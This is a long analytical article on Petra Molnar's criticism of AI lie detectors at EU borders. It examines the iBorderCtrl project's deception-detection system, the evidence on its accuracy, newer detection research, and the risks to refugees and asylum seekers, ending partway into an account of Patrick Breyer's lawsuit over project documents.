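# Petra Molnar on AI lie detectors and emotion recognition at borders

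## The iBorderCtrl project and Petra Molnar's work on it

Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist who studies border technology, has argued since 2019 that AI tools meant to detect deception or emotion in travellers' faces do not work. She also argues that governments endanger refugees and other migrants by testing such tools at borders. Her main example is iBorderCtrl, a research project that built an automated lie detector for the EU's external borders and ran trials in Hungary, Latvia and Greece.

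Deception detection means inferring from a person's behaviour or body signals that they are lying. The most familiar tool for this is the polygraph, which records signals such as pulse and sweating. Software that scores video of a face needs no body sensors or trained examiner, so a border agency could in principle use it on very large numbers of people. More than 700 million people enter the EU each year, according to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), and security officials were looking for quicker ways to check them. The EU was also preparing an Entry/Exit System that would take visitors' facial images and fingerprints, which would lengthen each check.

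### What the project built

iBorderCtrl ran from 1 September 2016 to 31 August 2019 under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme of the time. The EU paid the whole cost, €4,501,877.50, according to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*, a profile of the project by a non-profit research group. An IT company, European Dynamics, coordinated the work, as Doting (2021), in *Minority Report at the border*, notes. The Intercept counted 13 partners. Manchester Metropolitan University supplied the lie detector and Leibniz University Hannover handled the research on ethics. The Hungarian police and the Latvian and Polish border guards belonged to the consortium, as did a Greek security research centre, a Greek railway operator and several technology companies.

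The project's official objective was "faster thorough border control" for third-country nationals, people who are not citizens of an EU member state. *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the final report in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, specifies land crossings at roads, walkways and train stations. Guards were to carry portable units that worked even inside a bus or a train. The project planned to move as much of the check as possible to the days before the journey, so that travellers the system rated low-risk would pass quickly and guards could spend their time on the rest.

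iBorderCtrl's lie detector, the Automatic Deception Detection System (ADDS), was built on Silent Talker, an older lie detector that the Manchester researchers had patented. Other modules checked documents for forgery, matched faces, scanned palm veins and searched vehicles for hidden people.

Travellers completed the first stage on their own computers. They opened a web application, consented to the processing of their data, and uploaded a passport, a visa, tickets, hotel bookings and the details of any vehicle. An avatar of a border guard in a navy blue uniform then asked for their surname, citizenship and the purpose of their trip, among other things. The webcam filmed their answers, and ADDS turned small movements of the face and head into a deception score. The designers also meant the avatar to adapt its manner, acting sceptical after an answer that seemed false. After the interview,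 the application issued a QR code.

The second stage took place at the crossing. A guard scanned the code with a handheld device, which displayed the interview score out of 100. The guard also took biometric data and compared the traveller's face with the passport and with the images from the interview. A risk assessment tool then recalculated the risk by combining the interview score with these checks and with outside data, which could include the Twitter posts of travellers who consented. Low-risk travellers would get a short check and the others a more thorough one, and the guard decided whom to admit. According to CORDIS, the original plan also included a second round of automated lie detection at the border, while a human officer asked the questions.

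### How far it got

Establishing who took the test is harder than it should be. In 2018 the plan was a six-month pilot at four crossings, according to Biometric Update's *EU to pilot AI facial analysis to catch dishonest travelers*. The Commission said at the time that laboratory trials would come first, followed by trials in "realistic conditions along the borders", according to Meyer's 2018 Fortune report, *AI Lie Detector?*. Only passengers who consented would take part. The project's final report describes two phases of pilots in three countries, in which Hungarian, Latvian and Greek border officers evaluated the system, but it does not give the number of travellers.

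Accounts of the trials conflict. The European Commission, in *Parliamentary question* (2020), told the European Parliament that the trials had involved "only staff members of the project", citing the project as its source. Warin (2019), in *AI Border Guards are Being Tested at the Edge of Fortress Europe*, reports that for nine months travellers at the Hungarian-Serbian, Latvian-Russian and Greek-North Macedonian borders could choose to do the interview before they crossed.

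The best-documented case comes from The Intercept, whose reporter took the test in 2019 before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system marked four answers as false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian policeman told her that the system recommended further checks, which nobody carried out. She saw her result only after filing a request under European privacy law. Since she did not work for the project, the Commission's answer cannot be the whole truth. But her test does not establish that ordinary travellers took part for nine months, and Warin does not say how many people participated. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the test was voluntary, took place at a real border, and included at least one person from outside the project.

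The consortium published little about the results. Its Manchester members reported an accuracy of about 75% in a laboratory experiment on 32 people, a figure that the next section examines. The only published result from the border pilots is the final report's remark that they gave "very interesting and promising results of individual modules". The public documents listed on CORDIS include a flyer, a yearly communication report and the project's web portal. The EU released other papers, heavily redacted, only after Patrick Breyer, then a German member of the European Parliament, sued. His web page on the case, *iBorderCtrl*, says the responsible commissioner eventually conceded that the project had never worked out what share of respondents the software classed as potential liars, or how often it was wrong. If so, the pilots tested whether guards and travellers could operate the system, but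 not whether its verdicts were correct.

iBorderCtrl was still a prototype when its funding ended in August 2019, and no border force ever put it into operation. On its website, the project acknowledged that some of its technologies had no basis in existing law and would need "a democratic political decision" first, as Doting quotes it. In 2020 the European Commission said that the project "did not envisage the piloting or deployment of an actually working system". That is hard to accept, because the final report uses the word "pilots" throughout, and a technical document that AlgorithmWatch obtained gives the objective of moving one day "beyond research outcomes and onto real products on the market".

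### Similar tools before and since

iBorderCtrl was not the first attempt of its kind. In 2011 the UK Border Agency ran a trial of a lie detector that university researchers, some of them at Bradford, had developed with the defence company QinetiQ. In the United States, a team at the University of Arizona built AVATAR, a kiosk whose on-screen interviewer asks questions while cameras and sensors follow the face, voice, body and eyes. The team tried AVATAR on the southern US border and in Romania, and ran experiments in 2012 with border guards from several EU countries. Little is known about how these trials turned out. A company called Discern Science International later set out to sell AVATAR to borders and airports, as Verdict reported.

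The idea continued within the EU in TRESSPASS, a Horizon 2020 project on "risk-based border control" with a budget of around €8 million. The Dutch research institute TNO and the company VicarVision developed an interview tool for it, the Multi-Modal Communication Analysis Tool (MMCAT). The software picks out smiles, blinks, hand movements and changes of posture in a video of the interview. According to a project document quoted by AlgorithmWatch, the hypothesis is that such movements "can provide indicators of insincerity or nervousness" and so affect the traveller's risk level.

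Dutch media investigated MMCAT in June 2026, and NL Times' *Dutch researchers tested AI lie detection for EU border checks* (2026) reported the story in English. TNO replied that MMCAT was a research instrument tried on test subjects, and that the project had finished in 2021. Both developers deny that it is a lie detector, according to Investico, a Dutch platform for investigative journalism. The denial is true in a narrow sense, because the software flags behaviour and leaves the conclusion to the guard. But ADDS also left the decision to a guard, and the TRESSPASS website's answer to whether that project was studying lie detectors was "Yes, in the general sense".

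That summer, Raquel García Hermida-van der Walle, a liberal member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission about the Dutch tool. Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for migration, replied that the Commission had never funded projects "specifically developing 'lie detectors' for use in border checks". Eunews' *EU‑funded lie‑detectors for migrants make their debut* (2026) reports his answer. The word "specifically" matters because lie detection was one component of iBorderCtrl, not its sole purpose, yet the project's official objective promised an avatar interview "subject to lie detection". The 2026 reports therefore revealed a dispute over research that had ended five years earlier, not a new trial or a purchase by a border force.

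### Molnar's writings, and how accurate they are

Molnar worked as a refugee lawyer in Canada before she turned to border technology. In *AI and Surveillance at the Border*, a 2024 Weizenbaum Institute interview, she says she once "knew nothing about algorithms". That changed in 2018, when she and Lex Gill, a colleague at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, found that the Canadian government was using experimental technology in its immigration system. Their report covered the human rights risks of automated immigration decisions. Molnar is now associate director of the Refugee Law Lab at York University in Canada and a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

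Molnar turned to lie detectors in August 2019 with *Emerging Voices*, an article for the international law blog Opinio Juris. She asked what would happen if a refugee claimant had to face iBorderCtrl, and whether the software could allow for the effects of trauma on memory or for cultural differences in communication. In 2020 she wrote the report *Technological Testing Grounds* for EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Its title reflects an idea that runs through her later work, that states use borders to experiment on people who are poorly placed to object. When an EU court ruled on the iBorderCtrl documents in December 2021, she called for "stricter governance mechanisms" for such experiments in a comment included in EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*.

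Molnar's first book, *The Walls Have Eyes* (2024), covers border technology on several continents, and only a small part of it is about lie detectors. A review by García-Montes (2025), *Molnar’s The Walls Have Eyes*, quotes her question about iBorderCtrl: "What would dealing with an AI lie detector feel like?" She considers this through the case of a former client, a young man from the Caribbean who had survived a drive-by shooting and could not remember whether the car was grey or white. He lost his immigration case in Canada. Molnar argues that iBorderCtrl would have dismissed him as a liar even sooner. The scenario is hypothetical, since iBorderCtrl's avatar asked about identity, luggage and travel plans.

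The book also describes a defence fair in Athens where, according to Saunders (2025) in *Book Review*, AI lie detectors were on show beside robot dogs and AI-powered rifles. Saunders adds that Molnar does not explain in depth how each technology works, and attributes this to the secrecy around them. This explanation is fair for much of the book's material but less convincing for iBorderCtrl, because the Manchester researchers had published a description of their system in 2018.

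Molnar's second book, *Border Necrotechnics* (2026, open access), argues that automated border systems help decide whose lives count as expendable. The publisher's description names risk scoring, surveillance towers, biometric identity systems and predictive analytics, but neither it nor the chapter titles mention lie detectors. *The Racial Necrotechnics That Lead to Death By Design at Automated Borders* (Molnar, 2026), which introduced the book to a wider public, begins with a young Afghan woman who died after crossing into Greece, and with the cameras, drones and sensors that push people onto dangerous routes. Molnar's emphasis seems to have moved from tools that misjudge people to systems that expose them to death.

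Some of what Molnar has written about iBorderCtrl is wrong. In the 2019 article she described "a new project by a company called iBorderCtrl" that had introduced lie detectors at checkpoints in Hungarian, Latvian and Greek airports. No such company existed, and the project designed its system for land borders. Placing the tests in airports was a common mistake, which Meyer had already made in November 2018. The Intercept also described travellers who did the interview before they arrived at an airport. "Introduced" is misleading because it suggests a system in regular service, although elsewhere in the article Molnar calls the use of lie detectors "experimental".

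Molnar gets a date wrong in the 2024 interview. She says that the United States introduced robot dogs in 2022 and that AI lie detectors "were tested in Europe around the same time", but the iBorderCtrl trials had ended in 2019, and even TRESSPASS, which she does not mention, was over by 2021. Her wording is also imprecise elsewhere. In May 2024 the Berkman Klein Center (2024) quoted her on "AI lie detectors used at borders", which is defensible for a trial but easy to misread as describing routine practice. García-Montes, for example, read the book and described iBorderCtrl as a technology "deployed in the European Union".

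These mistakes matter to the question of who is responsible, but not to whether ADDS could tell a lie from the truth. A company that sells equipment to airports answers mainly to its customers, whereas iBorderCtrl spent public money and had police forces and universities among its members. Later in the same 2024 interview, Molnar correctly describes iBorderCtrl as a Horizon 2020 pilot developed with a British university, and she criticises academics for lending such projects their authority.

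## Whether the system could detect lies

Molnar called AI lie detectors at borders "nothing more than snake oil" in the 2024 Weizenbaum Institute interview, where she also said that iBorderCtrl does not work. She cited no test or figure, so the evidence has to come from other people, and much of it comes from the developers. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes how ADDS worked and reports the experiment behind its published accuracy.

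### How ADDS scored an answer

ADDS used ordinary webcam video, 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second. Small neural networks, programs that learn a task from labelled examples, found the head and eyes in each frame. Other components recorded each feature's state, such as whether the left eye was closed, half closed or open. A change from open to half-open is a micro-gesture. ADDS tracked 38 "channels", covering the eyes, the face, the angle of the head and a few other things. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2020) reports that one of the 38 was the person's sex.

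The software summarised each second of video, a "slot" of 30 frames, as a list of 38 numbers. It discarded any slot in which it had lost track of the face or either eye. Another neural network, trained on slots from truthful and deceptive people, then gave each remaining slot a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). An answer's score was the average of its slot scores. ADDS classed an answer as truthful if its score was −0.05 or below, deceptive if it was +0.05 or above, and "unknown" if it was in between.

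In an invented example, a traveller takes five seconds over a question and looks away for one of them, which leaves four valid slots. The slots score +0.40, −0.30, +0.20 and +0.10. The average is 0.40 ÷ 4 = +0.10, so ADDS classifies the answer as deceptive. If the last slot had scored −0.30, the average would have been zero and the answer would have been classified as "unknown".

A single second can therefore change the verdict, since the "unknown" band covers only a twentieth of the scale. ADDS also required no minimum amount of evidence, so it would classify an answer with only one valid slot. O'Shea and colleagues set the thresholds by hand, using data from their own experiment, and planned to adjust them again after the first pilot runs.

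### The suitcase experiment

The experiment had 32 participants, although the paper's abstract mentions 30. The researchers assigned 17 to deceive and 15 to tell the truth. Everyone packed a suitcase with clothes, toiletries and a boxed bottle of perfume. The truthful group kept their own identities and talked about a real friend or relative. The deceptive group received a false identity, a short life history and an invented relative in the EU. An accomplice of the researchers also put a forbidden item in each deceptive participant's perfume box: a test tube standing in for a biohazard, soap powder standing in for drugs, or seeds.

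A synthetic voice, accompanied by a still picture of a border guard, then asked 13 questions, starting with "What is your family name?" and going on to the contents of the case. A hidden experimenter clicked from one question to the next.

O'Shea and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. First, they pooled the slots from all participants, trained the network on most of them and tested it on the rest. The best network correctly classified about 96.55% of the truthful slots and 96.78% of the deceptive ones. These figures are almost no guide to how accurate ADDS would be with a stranger, because the network had been trained on other moments of the same interviews. Many test slots were probably also near-copies of training slots. The 448 video clips produced 86,586 one-second slots, about 193 per clip. Without overlap, the average clip would have lasted more than three minutes, which is too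 long for an answer such as a surname, so the slots must have overlapped heavily. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge the problem of testing the network on the people it was trained on, and treat the high figure as expected.

For a fairer test, they trained the network on 30 people and tested it on the other two, one truthful and one deceptive. They did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs. Average accuracy fell to 75.55% for truthful participants and 73.66% for deceptive ones.

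| Run | Truthful participant | Accuracy (%) | Deceptive participant | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, European | 100 | Man, Asian/Arabic | 57 |
| 2 | Man, Asian/Arabic | 50 | Woman, European | 36 |
| 3 | Man, Asian/Arabic | 50 | Woman, European | 100 |
| 4 | Man, European | 90 | Woman, European | 100 |
| 5 | Man, Asian/Arabic | 100 | Man, European | 10 |
| 6 | Man, European | 72 | Man, European | 100 |
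| 7 | Man, Asian/Arabic | 100 | Woman, European | 100 |
| 8 | Woman, European | 38 | Woman, Asian/Arabic | 100 |
| 9 | Man, European | 80 | Man, European | 60 |

The individual results behind these averages range from 10% to 100%. If the nine results in each column are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 57% to 94% for truthful people and about 47% to 100% for deceptive ones. The interval for deceptive people includes 50%, so that result is compatible with chance. O'Shea and colleagues aimed to test whether the method could beat chance by a statistically significant margin, but they report no significance test.

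The make-up of the sample raises a further doubt. Of the 32 participants, 22 were men and 10 were women; 22 were white Europeans and 10 were people whom the researchers classed as "Asian/Arabic". The researchers did not balance the truthful and deceptive groups. Seven of the ten women were in the deceptive group, but only ten of the 22 men. Someone who ignored the videos and guessed that every woman was lying and every man was telling the truth would have been right about 19 participants, or 59%.

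The nine runs fit that pattern closely. Accuracy averaged 87% for deceptive women and 57% for deceptive men, and was 38% for the only truthful woman in the test. The sample is much too small to prove that the network had learned to recognise women instead of lies, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged that they had too little training data, that the imbalance in sex and ethnicity might have influenced the network, and that they had not yet tuned it. They called the work a first stage and expected accuracy on new people to improve with a larger sample.

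Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik are harsher, arguing that the training data amounted to 30 people, fewer than the number of channels, rather than some 86,000 independent examples, because slots from one person resemble each other. They conclude that the network very probably overfitted, meaning that it learned quirks of its training examples that do not hold for other people. This would explain the large swings between participants. It does not fully explain away the 75%, because overfitting normally makes a model worse on people it has never seen.

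Earlier work on Silent Talker does not settle whether the system could detect lies, because its accuracy is disputed. O'Shea and colleagues give a range of 74% to 87% for the original 2006 study, while Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, give 63% to 70% for the same study. MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) gives a maximum of 80% for the years when co-inventor Janet Rothwell worked on the system. Rothwell told the magazine that the software failed completely if a participant wore glasses. The company that markets Silent Talker replied that its experiments had involved hundreds of people in total, but it keeps some of those experiments confidential.

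### What a flag would mean at a border

Even if the 75% is right, it does not follow that three out of four people flagged by ADDS would be liars. That share depends on the base rate, the proportion of travellers who are in fact lying. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik work this out with Bayes' rule, which combines the accuracy of a test with the base rate. They assume that 5% of travellers lie. ADDS flags 73.66% of liars and, by mistake, 24.45% of truthful people (100 − 75.55). The probability that a flagged person is lying is then:

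(0.7366 × 0.05) ÷ (0.7366 × 0.05 + 0.2445 × 0.95) ≈ 0.137

If 50 of 1,000 travellers were lying, ADDS would flag about 37 of them and miss 13. It would also flag about 232 of the 950 truthful travellers, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. About a quarter of all travellers would have to be lying for half the flags to be correct. If one traveller in 1,000 were lying, 99.7% of the flags would be false positives. The US National Research Council raised the same objection to mass polygraph screening in 2003.

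A defender of iBorderCtrl could answer that a flag was only meant to prompt a closer check. On the same figures, guards who checked the 269 flagged travellers would find 37 liars, compared with about 13 if they checked 269 travellers at random. That would be a real gain, though 232 of the checks would be needless. The gain depends entirely on the system being as accurate at a real crossing as it was in the laboratory, even with varied lighting and cameras and with travellers who have something at stake.

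The calculation also simplifies how the system worked by treating the laboratory percentages as the chance of flagging a whole traveller. In the border trials, according to The Intercept, the risk category depended on how many answers ADDS judged false. If the laboratory error rate applied to each answer, an honest traveller facing 16 questions could expect about four false positives (16 × 0.2445), the same number The Intercept's reporter had. One interview cannot establish an error rate, but hers looks more like the result of the published accuracy than of a malfunction. Pilots with many travellers whose truthfulness the researchers knew could have established one, but the consortium did not disclose the results of its border tests, as Minkin and Brandner note.

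### The dispute over theory

Many psychologists doubt that a person's face reliably shows whether they are lying. Ray Bull, a professor of criminal investigation who has advised British police on interviewing, told The Intercept that the project was "not credible" because there is no evidence that micro-gestures are an accurate way to measure lying.

Critics often trace the idea to Paul Ekman, an American psychologist who studied videos of known liars frame by frame. He concluded that people cannot fully control their faces when they feel a strong emotion, and that brief involuntary movements, which he called micro-expressions, can reveal a lie. Minkin and Brandner list the main objections. A micro-expression may reveal a suppressed emotion rather than a lie. Expressions of emotion may also vary with culture and social setting. When Ekman surveyed experts on emotion, only 16% favoured the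 model that his theory implies.

Molnar describes iBorderCtrl as "micro-expression analysis", and so do Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik. The developers reject that description. O'Shea and colleagues wrote that studies of micro-expressions were not "persuasive evidence for using the technique at border crossings". In their account, Silent Talker looks for much finer movements and learns which combinations of them accompany lies, so it doesn't need a psychological explanation for any single movement. O'Shea told MIT Technology Review, "We don't have a functioning model, and we don't need one."

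This reply answers some of the criticism. For example, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik point out that researchers typically film micro-expressions at 200 frames a second, because the shortest last only a twenty-fifth of a second. At 30 frames a second, such an expression fills about one frame. This is a serious objection to a detector of micro-expressions, but a weaker one to software that tracks blinks and head movements over a whole second.

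The developers' 2018 paper does offer some theory. It assumes that lying causes stress, mental effort, attempts at self-control or "duping delight", the pleasure of fooling someone, and that these states change how a person moves. But an honest traveller may also be stressed and trying hard to make a good impression. Ewout Meijer, a psychologist at Maastricht University, told the magazine that even if software detected facial expressions better than people do, that would not justify inferring deception from them. The company called such critiques "not relevant".

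Research on the cues supports the sceptics. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* cites a review of 158 supposed signs of deception, which found nearly three-quarters of them unrelated to lying and most of the others only weakly related. Silent Talker's designers combined dozens of channels because no single one was reliable. Many weak signals can be useful together, but only if they indicate lying in the same way in different people, and 32 volunteers are too few to show that. The words of an answer, which ADDS did not analyse, seem to be a better guide, since liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more often.

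Minkin and Brandner argue that if a tool separated lies from truth accurately enough, a disputed theory would not by itself make its use unjustified. They add that the tool should outperform human experts, because otherwise it would not help the guard who makes the decision. People without training are right about 54% of the time, barely better than chance, but trained parole officers reached 76.7% in one study, slightly above ADDS's average of about 75%. Minkin and Brandner conclude that the use of ADDS is not justified.

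The comparison with parole officers is the weakest part of Minkin and Brandner's argument. *Leveraging natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model* puts the accuracy of trained forensic professionals at about 59%, which ADDS would comfortably exceed. The officers and the software also did not judge the same lies. Their other objection, that the developers tested too few people under artificial conditions, is much stronger.

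With only 18 test results, all from one laboratory, only a sound theory could give reason to expect the same pattern at the Hungarian border. Accuracy across thousands of varied test cases could have been enough without one. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* criticises researchers who take a classifier's accuracy as proof that faces reveal deception. One of its examples is a lie detector for remote job interviews whose high accuracy came from four participants.

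### Whether newer systems do better

Deception detection methods have changed since 2018. Researchers now combine video with sound and use far larger neural networks, including the language models behind modern chatbots. Recent studies have tested whether systems work on people and situations absent from their training data, as a border authority would need.

The results are modest. *SVC 2025* (2025), by the organisers of a public competition, describes performance across different datasets as unsatisfactory. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports on the next round, in which 18 teams submitted results. The winners reached 71.35% with a system that turned facial measurements into written descriptions for a language model to interpret. The runners-up reached 57.62%, but that figure overstates how well their system worked. Its F1 score, a measure that is very low when a system hardly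 ever identifies one of the two classes correctly, was 7.69 out of 100, so it had probably given nearly every clip the same label.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepGPT*, trained a model that examines both face and voice. It set new records on three standard collections of videos, with accuracy between 61% and 73% when the training and test clips came from the same collection. On collections it had not seen, its accuracy averaged 60.11%.

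Huang and colleagues also tested the model on a television game show from four countries, in which contestants pretend to have someone else's profession. When they trained it on one country and tested it on another, it averaged 57.69%. A program that always answered "lie" would score about 67%, because two-thirds of the clips are lies. They nonetheless present the model's result as a sign of robustness.

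*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), which tested large language models on deception datasets, also notes that existing systems generalise poorly because the cues differ between individuals and cultures. *Experimental economics for machine learning* describes all the available datasets as severely limited. More capable models can extract more from a video, but they cannot find a common sign of lying if people do not share one.

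The boldest opposing claim is in the title of *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026), which adds that AI does so "much more correctly than human interviewers". That may be true and still be of little use at a border. People are poor at detecting lies, so a system can outperform them without being accurate, and a job applicant who exaggerates is in a very different position from a traveller facing a border guard.

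The newer studies weaken the case for ADDS because they show how much accuracy a system can lose outside the setting in which it was trained. If ADDS had been right about 60% of liars and 60% of truthful people at the border, and 5% of travellers were lying, only about one flag in 14 would have been correct. The best systems in the newer studies do somewhat better than chance on unfamiliar people, which counts against taking "snake oil" literally. But slightly better than chance results on clips from laboratories and game shows fall far short of a working lie detector for travellers, so the evidence supports Molnar on the practical point.

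## What the system would mean for people seeking protection

A lie detector that is only slightly better than chance would briefly delay most honest travellers at the border. Molnar is concerned with refugees, asylum seekers and other migrants, whom she calls people on the move, because a mistake could harm them far more. Her argument covers several rights, and the link between the lie detector and the harm is much more direct for some of them than for others.

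### Credibility, trauma and culture

Asylum seekers often have no documents or witnesses to prove what happened to them, so a claim may depend on whether an official believes their account. In her 2019 Opinio Juris article, *Immigration, Iris-Scanning and iBorderCTRL*, Molnar points out that officials have wide discretion in deciding whether a refugee's story is true or a marriage genuine, and she asks what would count as truthfulness if software made that judgment. Trauma can damage memory, and people from different cultures speak and hold themselves differently, so an honest person may seem evasive.

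Molnar's example is the former client who could not say whether the car was grey or white. He never faced an automated lie detector, but in her hypothetical, as García-Montes summarises it, iBorderCtrl would have relied "perhaps entirely" on that detail.

But ADDS ignored the words of an answer, so forgetting a colour would not in itself have counted against him. A man describing the day someone shot at him may look away or tense up, and the network could have mistaken this for lying, because it was trained on 32 volunteers talking about a suitcase. Molnar's point about culture applies more directly, because ADDS measured gaze and head movements.

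iBorderCtrl screened travellers in general and did not judge asylum claims. Its first stage also required a passport, which many people fleeing their countries do not have. But some refugees arrive by regular routes. The EU has no general visa for claiming asylum, so someone who travels on a visitor's visa to do so may have to hide the purpose of the trip. An accurate lie detector would be more dangerous to that person than an inaccurate one. *Programming the machine*, a study of AI and credibility at the border, considers regular crossings and asylum seekers together because European states already have policies meant to stop asylum seekers from arriving.

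### Discrimination, privacy and consent

Molnar argues that software can repeat the biases of the people and data behind it, and she notes that facial recognition works less well on women and on people with darker skin. Her evidence concerns programs that match a face to an identity, so it applies to iBorderCtrl's face-matching module but is weak evidence about ADDS. The unbalanced sample in the developers' own experiment is a better reason to worry about bias in ADDS. Nobody knows whether ADDS made more errors with some groups than with others, because the project never checked. The responsible commissioner admitted this, according to Breyer's web page.

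Marda and Jakubowska, who work for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, say neurodivergent people are also at risk, because their expressions may not match a developer's idea of how an emotion typically looks. They also cite an American programme that from 2007 taught airport officers to look for stress and deception in passengers' behaviour. The programme created a risk of racial profiling even though human officers, rather than software, judged the passengers. The US government's audit office called for cuts to its funding.

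Molnar's most serious privacy scenario is that a refugee's personal data could reach the government they fled. In the Weizenbaum Institute interview, she says states have already shared migrants' data with repressive governments, but she names no case. Her 2019 article adds that a state that persecutes gay people could abuse a Stanford algorithm that tried to infer sexual orientation from photographs. She offers no evidence that iBorderCtrl passed data to any foreign government. The risk would depend on what a working system stored and who could access it. The consortium's account of how it collected personal data is among the papers that remain at least partly secret.

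Rinaldi and Teo argue in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Border and Migration Control* that the usual focus on privacy and discrimination leaves out other harms, including the erosion of freedom of thought. A lie detector is an obvious case, since it is meant to find out what a person is trying to keep to themselves.

The project responded to many of these concerns by saying that participants had consented. Molnar doubts that consent means much when people cannot realistically refuse. In Forced Migration Review's *New technologies in migration*, she describes refugees in Jordan who must let an aid system scan their irises before they receive food. Most of the refugees whom journalists interviewed in one camp disliked the scans but felt they could not refuse if they wanted to eat.

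The comparison does not fit the iBorderCtrl trials, as far as anyone has documented them. The Intercept's reporter chose to take the test, and there is no sign that refusing would have kept her out of Hungary. The comparison fits the planned system better. If travellers who declined the interview faced a longer check or a guard's suspicion, their consent would mean less, especially if they had an urgent reason to cross.

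### Errors, appeals and the danger of return

Molnar also invokes the right to an impartial decision-maker and the right to appeal. To challenge a decision, a person needs to know the reason for it, and a deception score does not include one. The developers could not say which movements their network treated as signs of lying. Even the reporter, who had nothing at stake, learned her score only by making a legal request. Marda and Jakubowska argue that people cannot disprove what such a system concludes about their inner state. This slightly overstates the problem with iBorderCtrl, since a traveller could prove a surname or a hotel booking with a document. But their argument does fit an asylum claim that depends on events nobody else saw.

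Molnar asks whether the designer, the coder, the immigration officer or the algorithm itself would be liable for a mistake. As an example, she writes that the UK wrongly deported more than 7,000 foreign students in May 2018 after an algorithm found that they had cheated in an English test.

Several of these details are wrong. May 2018 is the date of the newspaper report she cites; the tests took place between 2011 and 2014, and the Home Office began cancelling visas in 2014. The figure of 7,000 estimates how many people were wrongly accused on the basis of the voice-recognition software's results, not how many were deported. The UK's National Audit Office reported in 2019 that the government had forcibly removed about 2,500 of the people accused, and that about 7,200 others had left on their own. Many people had cheated, and nobody has established how many of the accused were innocent. The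 testing company also had human listeners check the software's matches.

The corrected story fits Molnar's question better than her own version does. Software flagged students as suspects, employees of a private company confirmed the suspicion, and a ministry cancelled the visas. The employees' check did not prevent wrongful accusations, and when an innocent student complained, the company and the ministry could each blame another part of the process.

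The gravest harm on Molnar's list is a breach of non-refoulement, the rule against returning people to a place where they face persecution or serious harm. She warns that errors and poor training data can lead to "unjust deportation back to persecution or torture". With iBorderCtrl, a false positive from ADDS could have made this more likely, but a guard would also have had to conclude after a closer check that the refugee was lying, and officials would then have had to send the person back without examining the need for protection. That last step would be unlawful whatever the score, because someone who lies about a hotel booking still has the right not to be sent back to torture. Nobody has reported such a case from the trials.

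### Would the guard really decide?

The project's main defence is that ADDS only advised and a border guard decided. Molnar accepts that the system would select people for further screening by a human officer, and writes that this "might seem innocuous". Whether it is innocuous depends on what guards do with a score.

Critics often assume that officials would follow the system's output. In Patrick Breyer's 2023 press release *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, his party colleague Anja Hirschel warns that a tool meant to support human decisions can quickly end up making them. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) raises the same concern about ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who do not need a visa, and suggests that officials could rely too heavily on its risk scores. Neither piece reports a test of how officials behave.

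Experimental evidence is more mixed. Von Schenk and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, gave some participants access to a program that detected lies better than people did. Participants without the program were reluctant to accuse anyone of lying. Only a minority of those with access asked for its prediction, but that minority consistently relied on it when making accusations. People who received a prediction without asking were less willing to follow it when it suggested a lie. A guard using iBorderCtrl would have been in the same position as this last group, because the score appeared automatically.

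In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*) found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. In one of the experiments, participants were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The researchers did not find this pattern among civil servants, whom they tested shortly after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. Such selective deference would be a serious problem at a border, where a guard might ignore a flag on one traveller and act on the same flag for another.

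In the only known observation from iBorderCtrl, the Hungarian police did not act on the system's recommendation about The Intercept's reporter, which is some evidence against blind obedience. But one case during a trial is weak evidence about routine work. Guards in regular service would have queues to clear, and the system was meant to save them time. A guard who examined everyone independently of the score would save none. The defence that the guard decides is therefore in tension with the system's purpose, even if guards are not especially inclined to trust machines.

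Human officers are biased and inconsistent too, but this would count in favour of ADDS only if ADDS reduced the bias, and the project did not measure that. The evidence of human bias is strong. Large studies of asylum decisions in the United States and France, cited on Verfassungsblog, found a high degree of arbitrariness and discrimination. Molnar agrees that algorithms share the weaknesses of human decision-makers, and in the Weizenbaum interview she proposes using AI to audit immigration judges instead. This makes sense because auditors can look for patterns across thousands of decisions without claiming to know whether any one person lied.

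Molnar has looked to human rights law for a remedy. The legal scholar Ramji-Nogales, who reviewed one of Molnar's earlier articles for Jotwell, is less hopeful, because human rights law gives limited protection in administrative decisions and lacks specific rules for such technology. Ramji-Nogales suggests pressing large technology companies to meet standards set by an independent body. In her published response, Molnar describes the lack of regulation but does not address Ramji-Nogales's doubt about human rights law.

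### Breyer's lawsuit over the documents

Any legal challenge to a system like iBorderCtrl would need information about it. Patrick Breyer tried to get such information through the EU's rules on public access to documents. On 5 November 2018, he first asked the European Commission for papers on the project's development, according to ARTICLE 19's *EU*. The Research Executive Agency, the EU body that managed the grant, released one document in full and another in part. It withheld the rest to protect the consortium's commercial interests.

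Breyer asked again three weeks later and agreed that the agency could black out the names of individuals. In January 2019 it released more, but still withheld some papers entirely. According to the EU General Court's *Sitzungsbericht* (2021), a summary prepared for the hearing, these included the first report by the project's ethics adviser. Breyer sued in March 2019.

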